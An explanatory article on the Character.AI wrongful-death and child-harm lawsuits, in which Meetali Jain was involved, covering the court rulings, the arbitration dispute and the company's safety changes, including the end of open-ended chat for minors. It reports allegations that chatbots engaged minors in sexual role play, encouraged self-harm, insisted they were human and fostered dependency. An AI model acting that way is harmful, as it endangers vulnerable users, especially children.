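# Meetali Jain and the Character.AI lawsuits after Garcia: the 2025 suits, the end of teen chat and the settlement

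## Jain, Character.AI and the first lawsuits

Meetali Jain is a lawyer and the founder of Tech Justice Law, which litigates and campaigns over harm from technology products. She was co-counsel in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Megan Garcia filed the suit in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character Technologies, usually called Character.AI, makes the app of that name, on which users talk with AI characters. A second suit followed in Texas that December, and families filed three more in Colorado and New York in September 2025. Character.AI then ended open-ended chat (unscripted conversation with a character) for under-18s, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle.

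Jain began her career representing detainees accused of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, including at Guantanamo Bay, according to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* page, and later litigated over human rights, immigration and corporate power. She moved into disinformation and other technology harms in 2017 and founded Tech Justice Law, called the Tech Justice Law Project in its 2025 documents, in 2023. It worked on Garcia's case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, Matthew Bergman's law firm. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, was their technical adviser. According to its *Litigation Case Study*, it briefed the lawyers on how the app works and researched the app's design, so its comments on the case come from the plaintiffs' side.

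### The founders and the Google deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers at Google before they founded Character.AI. Shazeer and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design used in most of today's language models (SiliconANGLE, *Google rehires founders of consumer chatbot startup Character.AI*, 2024). Shazeer and De Freitas both worked on LaMDA, a large language model (LLM) that specialised in open-ended conversation. An LLM is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language of its own.

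This account comes mostly from Garcia's allegations, as set out by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Order* (2025). In 2021 the pair wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to form Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its model, in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares).

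In August 2024, Character.AI licensed its language model to Google, and both founders went back to Google. Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, reported for Reuters that the licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still license the model to others. The company did not disclose the price. Garcia put it at $2.7 billion and alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company".

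The licence explains why Google drew so much attention in these cases, but Garcia's claim against the company cannot rest on it alone, because her son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024, months before the deal. Her case against Google therefore relies on the earlier history of LaMDA and the cloud contract. Google answered that it neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor in Character.AI and one of its suppliers.

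### Garcia's claims

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. Garcia alleges that he became dependent on characters that drew him into romantic and sexual exchanges, and that he withdrew from the life around him. She told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that when he wrote about suicide, no character told him to talk to a human who could help, and that the app had no way to alert an adult.

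In her original complaint, Garcia (2024) sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The claims included wrongful death, product liability, negligence, unjust enrichment, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The complaint rests mainly on three legal ideas, which recur in every later suit.

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. A *design defect* is a danger that comes from how the maker designed the product, even if it works exactly as intended. Garcia's examples include characters that type "Uhm", imitate nervous stuttering and insist they are real people when a user asks.

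*Failure to warn* means that the maker did not disclose a product's dangers. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and Garcia alleges that she would have kept Sewell off it had she known the dangers. The claim's weakness is that a parent who already knew the risk, or who never read the warnings provided, cannot say that a missing warning caused the harm.

*Negligence* does require carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. In the chatbot cases, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants released a humanlike companion to the public, including children, although researchers at Google had already raised the concern that people would read too much meaning into a machine's words.

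### The ruling of 21 May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway's order did not find that Character.AI caused Sewell's death.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request.

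On product liability, the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service. Conway held that it is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product because the injured man blamed a defect in the app rather than any idea it conveyed. The missing age check, the lack of a reporting tool and users' inability to screen out indecent content are fairly easy to classify as defects in the app.

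The humanlike mannerisms are harder to classify because they are a design choice but reach the user as words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" and did not go further, which probably left the hardest question in the case for later. Even so, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats Garcia as the case that extended this design-centred analysis from social media to chatbots.

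Google remained a defendant under two theories. The first treats it as the maker of a component, like a company that supplies a faulty part for someone else's car. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google helped to integrate it. Conway said that merely using technology similar to LaMDA would not have been enough. The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models to show knowledge, and to computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs to show substantial help.

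Both founders said that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the ordinary routes to jurisdiction failed, but argued that the company was the founders' "alter ego", so completely under their control that the court should disregard the legal separation. Conway found allegations that "conceivably could support" this. She denied the founders' motions for the time being, allowed Garcia to gather evidence on the point, and let the founders try again after 90 days. Shazeer renewed his motion, and Garcia's lawyers were opposing it by 8 September 2025, according to the footnotes to her testimony.

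### What Conway left undecided about speech

All the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government, including the courts, from penalising protected speech and covers the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' messages.

Conway agreed that a company may assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller once did in challenging a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared their characters to those in video games, and the chats to exchanges on social media, without explaining how they were alike.

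Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case, *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the model decides which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation than to one where people write the rules themselves. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

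The same day, Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, declared in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that what the model writes is "not protected speech", because expression requires a human intention that the model's output does not have. It also said that the language model is a product and that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction". All three statements go beyond the order. On the product question, Conway ruled only on the app and only for some claims, and she postponed the jurisdiction question. On intention, she agreed with the defendants that the test Garcia's lawyers proposed belongs to a different line of cases, about conduct that carries a message, though she added that all speech must be expressive in some way.

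Tech Justice Law's later case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, mentions the early stage of the case but still describes the judge as concluding that chatbot output lacks the intent that speech requires. Jain's own remarks, in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, were partly more careful. She correctly said that the ruling recognised "a grieving mother's right to access the courts". She also said that it "sets a new precedent", which is true only loosely, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

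Character.AI sought the permission needed in a federal case to take the speech question to an appeals court immediately. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech non-profit, backed the request in June 2025, as did a brief from two digital-rights groups, CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool is used. The rights at stake belong to developers and users, and FIRE notes that nobody claims them for the chatbot itself. In its view, developers make expressive decisions when they train and tune a model, and users add their own expression when they steer a conversation, so the result is "collaborative, but unquestionably expressive". FIRE argues that if the First Amendment didn't cover such output, the government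 could regulate what AI systems tell people almost without limit, and private litigants could suppress ideas they dislike by threatening to sue. Courts have long rejected suits that blame musicians, game developers or publishers for the effects of their work.

FIRE argued for haste on the grounds that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited a 1997 appeals court decision that hundreds of courts later followed. The decision concerned Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

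The objection seems persuasive for the messages. It would be odd if a story lost all constitutional protection because a model had helped to write it. It is less clear how the objection applies to claims about a missing age check or reporting tool, which Conway's product ruling protects best. FIRE also argues at points as though she had held that LLM output is not speech. Jain's organisation reads the order in much the same way, but welcomes it.

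*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early victories like this one offer plaintiffs "false hope", and also that such suits could end up extinguishing the AI industry. The company's lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on that industry, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, while the company stressed in its public statement that it cared deeply about users' safety.

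### The Texas suit and the fight over arbitration

On 9 December 2024 two Texas families sued the same defendants in federal court on behalf of a 17-year-old boy with autism, J.F., and an 11-year-old girl, B.R. They alleged that characters had exposed J.F. to sexual content, encouraged him to harm himself, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Their claims largely matched Garcia's, but they added one under the federal law on children's online privacy. Besides money, the families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed its defects.

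J.F.'s mother appeared before the Senate subcommittee as "Jane Doe" on 16 September 2025, at the hearing where Garcia testified. *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025) confirms that she is a plaintiff, since it uses the initials under which she sued, describes the lawsuit as her own and attaches the complaint.

The complaint in A.F.'s case names the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center as the plaintiffs' attorneys. A March 2025 filing by the company lists Jain among the plaintiffs' counsel who had conferred with the company's lawyers five days earlier. Tech Justice Law also calls A.F. its client, although Law360's public case page, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*, does not include it among the ten firms listed.

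In that motion, Character.AI asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process in which a neutral arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. The company argued that both children had accepted its terms of service when they opened their accounts, and that those terms send every dispute to arbitration and let the arbitrator decide whether a given dispute belongs there. It said a minor may be able to cancel a contract, but the contract exists until then, so the arbitrator should decide the question of the children's age too. Character.AI also argued that the children could not disown the terms while they still meant to use the app.

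A.F. described the same events to the senators as an attempt to silence her. She said the company was holding her son to a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. By her account, it had warned that refusing arbitration would mean years of appeals, then declined to take part when the family filed for arbitration to have the contract voided. She said it had also made her son sit for a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. Character.AI's motion supports part of her account, since it asked the judge to freeze the case during any appeal if the company lost. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read Sewell's last messages but she had not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

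Two weeks after the hearing, one of the Texas families told the court that it had won a partial award from an arbitrator, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay On Chatbot* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover the claims. By 21 October, a magistrate judge had reopened the court case for that family's child, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

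## The three suits filed in Colorado and New York in September 2025

Eleven months after Garcia sued, three more families sued Character.AI in federal court. They named the same defendants she had, including Alphabet, which she had since dropped from her case.

| Case | Child | Court and case number | Filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montoya* | Juliana Peralta, 13, of Thornton, Colorado | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02907 | 15 September |
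| *E.S.* | "T.S.", 13, of Larimer County, Colorado | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02906 | 15 September |
| *P.J.* | "Nina", 15, of Saratoga County, New York | Northern District of New York | 16 September |

The Social Media Victims Law Center's announcement (2025) swapped the surnames of Juliana's parents. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) correctly names them as Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, and the case title in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* begins with the mother's surname. Some press accounts date all three filings to the Monday and others to the Tuesday, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports filings on both days. This matches Law360's dates for *Montoya* and *P.J.*, and MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child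 safety in Colorado* (2025) had already reported two Colorado suits on the Monday.

The families make the same basic argument as in Garcia. They allege that Character.AI designed its characters to pass for people, with emojis, typos and emotional language that foster dependency, and drew children in with free access and familiar figures from anime, Marvel and Harry Potter. All three complaints allege that characters brought sexual themes into chats with minors, and call this "sexual abuse". The legal claims are mainly strict liability and negligence, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025).

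John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability in such cases. Quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that strict liability assumes courts can foresee all its consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems whose large benefits are harder to see than their harms. His argument doesn't apply to the negligence claims. It also seems weaker against a demand for an age check or a crisis message than against liability for everything a model writes.

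### Who brought the suits

The law firms Social Media Victims Law Center and McKool Smith announced the suits as their own. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage names Jain or her organisation as counsel. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports that Bergman's firm represented all three families, and NTD attributes the text of the *Montoya* complaint to Bergman.

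Jain's absence from the announcement proves little by itself, because the announcement also credits the Florida and Texas suits to Bergman's firm alone. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* also omits her organisation from its list of firms, although she was counsel in that case.

Her organisation's statements are better evidence of Jain's role. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025), published six weeks after the filings, distinguishes the organisation's "original lawsuit" from "additional cases filed in recent weeks". The organisation usually claims shared work: Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* says that it sued in Texas with Bergman's firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project says the two "co-filed" seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. A profile of Jain, The Bureau of Investigative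 Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), discusses Garcia's case and one of the OpenAI cases but none of the September families. Jain was therefore most likely a commentator on these three suits, and a partner of their lead lawyer only in other cases.

Sources also differ on the number of suits. Bergman's firm mentioned "two previous complaints", its own in Florida and Texas, which makes five with the new ones. Mealey's counted six known suits over harm to minors from the company's chatbots. The firm probably counted only its own cases, while Mealey's may have included one by other lawyers or counted the two Texas families as separate cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) also reached six, but its total includes litigation against OpenAI. The sixth suit can't be the Virginia one in Mealey's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried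 On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025), because that suit came to light only in December.

### Juliana Peralta

Juliana downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 without her parents' knowledge. She felt left out by her friends and began to confide in Hero, a character based on one in the video game *Omori*. The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of her chats. Hero's replies were sympathetic, and some suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt. Her parents allege that Hero also encouraged her to keep coming back to the app, and that its characters engaged her in sexually explicit conversations.

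In October 2023 Juliana told Hero that she was going to write a suicide letter. Hero replied by asking her to stop and promising that they would work through it together. Her mother had noticed that she was struggling and had made an appointment with a therapist, which Hero encouraged Juliana to keep. Juliana died on 8 November, about a week before the appointment.

Her parents allege that the defendants gave her no crisis resources, did not alert her family or the authorities, and let the chats continue. They asked for damages, changes to protect minors, and an order withdrawing the app until the company fixed its defects. In *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, Bergman told CBS News that a shutdown until the app was safe for children came "first and foremost".

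These facts probably support a product-defect claim better than Garcia's did. Garcia alleged that a character encouraged her son shortly before he died, so her case depended partly on what the messages said. Hero's messages tried to talk Juliana out of suicide. Her parents say the app lacked a feature it should have had, and Conway's ruling in Garcia's case had treated missing features as product defects. A safer design was also plainly possible. As The Washington Post points out, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had for years answered searches or posts about suicide with helpline details. Character.AI confirmed that it first added a pop-up with such details around October 2024.

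Causation would have been harder to prove. Juliana's parents would have had to show that a helpline message or an alert would probably have changed what happened, although she was already isolated before she started using Hero and had posted about her mental health on other platforms. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that the right support at a critical moment can help a person who is considering suicide, and that a chatbot can provide it. This makes the parents' account plausible in general, but it can't establish what would have happened to Juliana. The defence could also have cited the advice to see a therapist against the claim that the chats cut her off from other people.

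The missing warning was a difficult argument for Juliana's mother because she hardly knew of the app. She occasionally checked the apps on Juliana's phone, but associated this one with her daughter's interest in anime and Disney characters, so a warning inside it might never have reached her. The age rating mattered more, because Apple's store rated the app for ages 12 and over and so did not require a parent's approval. A higher rating might have let her mother decide. But Apple was not a defendant, so this argument works mainly against Character.AI, and only if the company was responsible for the rating.

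Anthony May, founder of the legal business Need An Attorney, told NTD that courts can hold AI companies to a human standard of care, but that parents also have a duty to supervise. He thought closer supervision would have been appropriate once it was clear that Juliana needed outside help. Her family already had her charge her devices in the hallway at night.

Juliana died nearly four months before Sewell, though her family did not learn until 2025 that she had discussed suicide with a chatbot. Her death makes it harder to treat his as an isolated event. It helps less in proving negligence, because the company could not have learned from Sewell's death in time to protect her. Her parents would have had to show that the company should have foreseen the danger earlier, from its founders' knowledge of Google's research or from what users were typing into the app.

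Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at Bergman's firm, noticed that both children had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their journals. The firm took this as a sign that both believed they could enter the reality the app created. Juliana discussed the idea with Hero, but people also discuss "shifting" to another reality in online forums, so the phrase doesn't show that either child got it from Character.AI.

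Character.AI offered the family its sympathy and told CBS News that it invests "tremendous resources in our safety program". It cited self-harm resources, features for minors, and reviews of new features by ConnectSafely, an online-safety organisation. *More families sue Character.AI developer*, Gold's report for CNN, gives a fuller version of the statement that also mentions a separate experience for under-18s and a tool called Parental Insights. The statement is a weak answer to *Montoya*, because the company added its crisis pop-up about a year after Juliana's death, but it is more relevant to the other two cases.

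### Nina

Nina loved storytelling, and her mother believed the characters were for creative writing help. According to the complaint, characters from children's books began sexual role play with her, and another character called her mother "not a good mother". Once, when parental time limits were about to lock the app, Nina wrote that she wanted to die. Her family alleges that the chatbot continued the conversation.

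In December 2024, Nina's mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina attempted suicide soon afterwards and spent five days in intensive care. In a letter written beforehand, she said the chatbots made her feel loved and gave her an escape into another world. She survived and stopped using the app. The Washington Post gives her age as 14, which may have been her age at the time.

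This family probably had the best failure-to-warn claim of the three. Nina's mother kept her off the app once she learned of its dangers, which is good evidence that an earlier warning would have led her to act sooner. Garcia could only allege that she would have done the same for her son. The company could have answered that Nina's mother already knew her daughter was using the app too much, since she had been struggling with Nina's constant wish to be on it. But a parent can know that a child spends too long on a writing app without knowing that its characters engage her in sexual role play.

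Causation is harder to show in Nina's case because she attempted suicide after losing access to the app. The defence could have blamed the sudden block, or distress unrelated to Character.AI. Her family argued that her reaction showed how dependent the design had made her. That seems reasonable, particularly given what she wrote herself, but a jury would have needed expert evidence to separate dependency on the app from the troubles that may have drawn her to it. Unlike Juliana and Sewell, Nina could at least have testified.

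By December 2024 Character.AI had a crisis pop-up, so her lawyers could not say, as Juliana's could, that there was none. They would have had to show that the pop-up failed in her chats or came too late.

### T.S.

T.S. has a medical condition and needed a smartphone for health apps. Her parents, E.S. and K.S., distrusted social media, so they blocked internet and app access with Family Link, Google's parental-control service, and vetted every app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered she had been using Character.AI anyway. They allege that she became addicted and had obscene conversations with characters designed to express sexual fetishes, which left her isolated and confused. The Social Media Victims Law Center blamed "device and app backdoors" but didn't explain how she got past the controls.

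A jury could hardly conclude that T.S.'s parents took no interest in what she did online. Their precautions also support the argument that a product needs its own age check if children can reach it despite strict controls. Conway had accepted a missing age check as a possible defect. If T.S. was still using the app in the summer of 2025, her case would also have tested the newer protections for under-18s that Character.AI cited in its reply.

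The same precautions weaken the claim that Character.AI failed to warn the parents. E.S. and K.S. already regarded such apps as risky and would not knowingly have allowed this one, so a warning would probably have added little. The company could also have argued that the phone or Family Link was at fault. The alleged sexual exchanges are serious, but isolation and confusion are harder to prove and to value in damages than a death or a stay in intensive care.

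### Google's rating and Family Link

Garcia's surviving theories were that Google had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped its maker. The new suits made similar claims, and the *Montoya* complaint called Google "effectively a co-creator" of the app because it had supplied infrastructure and money. The suits also challenged Google's own dealings with parents. Nina and her mother alleged that the app's Google Play rating was fraudulent because it indicated to parents that Character.AI was suitable for children as young as 13. Gold reported that two of the three complaints alleged that Family Link had failed to protect the children and had led their parents to believe the app was safe.

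These claims would have let the families pursue Google without proving that it helped build the model. At the time of the suits, the app was still rated "Teen" on Google Play, meaning suitable for ages 13 and up. In Apple's store, CBS News found it rated 17+ and The Washington Post found it rated 18+.

Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. If so, it is hard to call the rating Google's own lie. The families would probably have had to show that Google kept displaying a rating it knew was wrong. They had some material for this, since they alleged that people within Google had flagged the dangers of such chatbots years earlier. They would also have needed a parent who relied on the rating, and Nina's mother is a plausible example. Juliana's parents did not know she had the app, and T.S.'s parents had not approved it, so for them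 Family Link's failure would have mattered more than the rating.

Google also described itself and Character.AI as "completely separate, unrelated companies" and denied any role in designing or managing the start-up's technology. "Unrelated" is an overstatement, because Google had licensed Character.AI's model and rehired its founders. Nina's suicide attempt, unlike the two deaths, came after that deal. The later date helps her case less than it may appear to, because the licence gave Google access to Character.AI's technology but doesn't show that Google had any control over the app.

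### Who is responsible for the words

The company's spokesperson told The Washington Post that users had created almost all of the characters. The families alleged that the characters' output "is created by" the company, because its model largely determines how they behave. Who created the output could have mattered under Section 230, which covers only users' posts, though Bloomberg Law noted in October 2025 that no chatbot company had yet relied on it.

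In answer to the First Amendment defence, Bergman told Bloomberg Law that chatbot output does not communicate anyone's thoughts, because developers set rough parameters and then the system is "on its own". Yet the *Montoya* complaint blames "deliberate programming choices" and calls the characters' words text that the defendants created. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company can deliberately build a flirtatious chatbot without intending any particular sentence, but defence lawyers would surely have quoted one against the other.

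Eugene Volokh, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks emotional manipulation cannot distinguish chatbots from protected expression, because most great literature is manipulative. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and he doesn't want juries deciding whether that was unreasonable. The comparison works for a story that a model writes on request, but less well for Hero, because Shakespeare's text is the same for every reader, while Hero's replies went to one 13-year-old who kept mentioning suicide.

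Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) compared chatbots to video games. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent games to children, so the First Amendment remains relevant even when the user is a minor. She also warned that if chatbot output were unprotected, a government could restrict which political views chatbots express. Bergman called it "repugnant" to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to receive sexual grooming from a machine.

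Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, offered these families a more promising argument. She said a chatbot's output can be speech and still fall outside constitutional protection, as threats, incitement and sexual exploitation do. A court that agreed could have allowed the claims about sexual chats with children without first deciding whether a language model's output is speech. This would have helped less with the claims about Hero's pep talks, where the families' best argument was still that safeguards were missing.

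No judge in Colorado or New York is known to have ruled on these claims. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists coverage of the filing and the settlement, but no ruling between them. On 6 January 2026 the parties to the Texas case jointly announced a settlement that they expected would also resolve the similar cases, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

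## Character.AI's safety changes and the end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, six weeks before the parties to the Texas case announced a settlement. Over the previous year, it had added smaller safeguards, announcing each of the first two sets within days of a new lawsuit.

### The first safeguards

Character.AI's first set of safety changes came on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which dates the changes from the company's blog posts, lists a pop-up that directs users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. The company also added a notice that users see after an hour-long session, reworded its disclaimer that the AI is not a real person, and adjusted its models to reduce minors' exposure to sensitive or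 suggestive material.

The second set of safety changes came on 12 December, three days after the Texas families sued. Teenagers now had a separate language model, which a spokesperson called "more conservative" in CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. The company wanted it to limit romantic content in particular. Minors could no longer publish characters, and the company intended to show them only characters that its safety staff had reviewed. Characters presented as psychologists, therapists or doctors stayed, with a stronger warning not to rely on them for professional advice. Teenagers would have less control than adults over the time notices, and Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the notices.

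These protections depended on users giving their real age. The company had a tool to stop people who failed the age check from trying again, but a child who entered an adult's birthdate the first time got the adult model. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told Axios that the company wanted the app to be both "engaging and safe". That is hard to do for children, because most of the features that make a character engaging are ones the families call defects.

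Parental Insights followed on 25 March 2025. It sent parents a weekly email with their teenager's average daily time on the app, the characters the teenager used most and the time spent with each, but no chat content. According to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), the teenager had to sign up and supply the parent's email address. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a press report that a child could stop the emails by changing the address on the account.

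Julia Freeland Fisher, who directs education research at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that the time figures could still help parents, since heavy chatbot use is associated with worse emotional well-being. But the tool was of little use to parents who did not know about the app. T.S.'s parents, for example, would have received the emails only if she had asked the company to send them.

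### How the app behaved before the ban

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, made the most detailed allegations about this period when he sued the company and its two founders in state court on 8 January 2026. He relies heavily on consumer protection law and accuses them of misleading parents about the app's safety. He is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation and a court order to make the app safe.

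Coleman's office blacked out many of the examples in the original complaint, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, that one chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and encouraged them to starve. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply, according to the Kentucky Attorney General.

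Kentucky dates these examples to 2025, when the crisis pop-up and the teenagers' model were already in place. The Kentucky Attorney General presents the March email and a minor's complaint from June as proof that the changes of December 2024 did not work. If the examples are accurate, they are evidence against the earlier safeguards but not against the later ban, since the email and the complaint both predate it.

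Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the example chats are unclear and that the filing does not give every user's age, although it alleges that some were children. Without a user's age, it is impossible to tell whether the messages came from the teenagers' model or the adult one.

Other evidence suggests that the app's chatbots could continue flirtatious or sexual conversations after users said they were underage. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, and Character.AI later removed it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance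 on companion chatbots, one user describes telling a bot that they were underage and receiving more sexual messages. Neither account measures how often this happened, but both show why a separate model for declared minors could not protect a child who had signed up as an adult.

### The announcement of 29 October 2025

The September lawsuits and regulators both added to the pressure on Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission was examining seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI, and the company said regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter had influenced its decision.

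In its statement to Nolan, the company said it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day, reduce the limit over the following weeks, and remove open-ended chat for them by 25 November. A company post of 21 November, which the Kentucky Attorney General cites, moved the date to the 24th. Minors could no longer chat with characters at all as of Tuesday the 25th, according to aggregoctt's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*.

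To find its minors, the company introduced age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a model built in-house, combined with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. PiunikaWeb took a fuller explanation from an employee's post on Reddit:

1. The company's system predicts a user's age, starting with their behaviour on the app.
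2. Anyone it predicts to be under 18 goes straight to the restricted version.
3. Users who say they are adults can submit a selfie.
4. If the selfie does not settle the question, they need a government identity document.

Under this design, only users whom the system classifies as minors have to prove their age. A 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate is never asked for a selfie if the model classifies them as an adult. Adults wrongly classified as minors have to submit a photograph, and perhaps a passport or driving licence, to regain access.

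The company also promised to establish and fund an AI Safety Lab, which MLex (2025) describes as an independent non-profit for safety research on AI entertainment. The lab's independence would be limited if Character.AI remained its only funder.

Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The main replacement for chat was Stories, which the company launched the week of the ban and called "a guided way to create and explore fiction". Users choose characters and set up a scenario instead of chatting freely, so a character cannot reply to whatever a child confides.

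Karandeep Anand, by then chief executive, called the decision a "very, very bold move" in an interview with The Verge, reproduced in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Users spent much less time on the other features than on chat. He said fewer than 10% of users gave an age under 18, but the company could not know the real number until the new model was running. The Kentucky Attorney General puts the app's monthly users at more than 20 million, so there could have been up to about two million declared minors alone.

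### Jain's response

In a statement the same day, Jain welcomed the decision as a "good first step" but said the company should have taken it before launching the app to everyone. She also called it a "classic move in the tech industry's playbook", in which a company launches worldwide, harms young people and then makes "minimal product changes". Her complaint about timing is fair, since the app ran for two years without a crisis pop-up. The word "minimal" fits the earlier safeguards better than this one, which removed the app's main feature for every user known to be a minor.

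Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s but let them keep their accounts. Jain's statement wrongly says that the company decided "to raise the minimum age to 18 and above", and the Tech Justice Law Project likewise announced that the limit had gone up from 13. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, still gives 16 as the minimum age for an account and says that under-18s will have access to Stories. Jain probably understood that minors could stay on the service, because she said in an interview that the company had talked of offering them other entertainment without explaining what it meant.

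Because minors can still use the app, Character.AI remains responsible for them. It has to make Stories safe for them and protect their data, and if its age model misclassifies them as adults, they could regain access to open-ended chat. A minimum age for the whole app would have avoided some of these problems, but it would also have given teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age.

Jain also criticized the company for not explaining how it would verify users' ages. This was partly unfair, because the company had announced its own model and the use of outside tools that day. But parents cannot learn from the names of the tools how many minors the system misses, or what happens to someone whose age it gets wrong.

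She also said the company had not shown that its methods would preserve privacy. This demand is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because stricter checks usually need more personal data. Checking identity documents would probably catch more teenagers than predicting age from behaviour, but every adult would have to supply them. Jain does not say in her statement which method she would prefer. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also worried about how age checks would affect their privacy.

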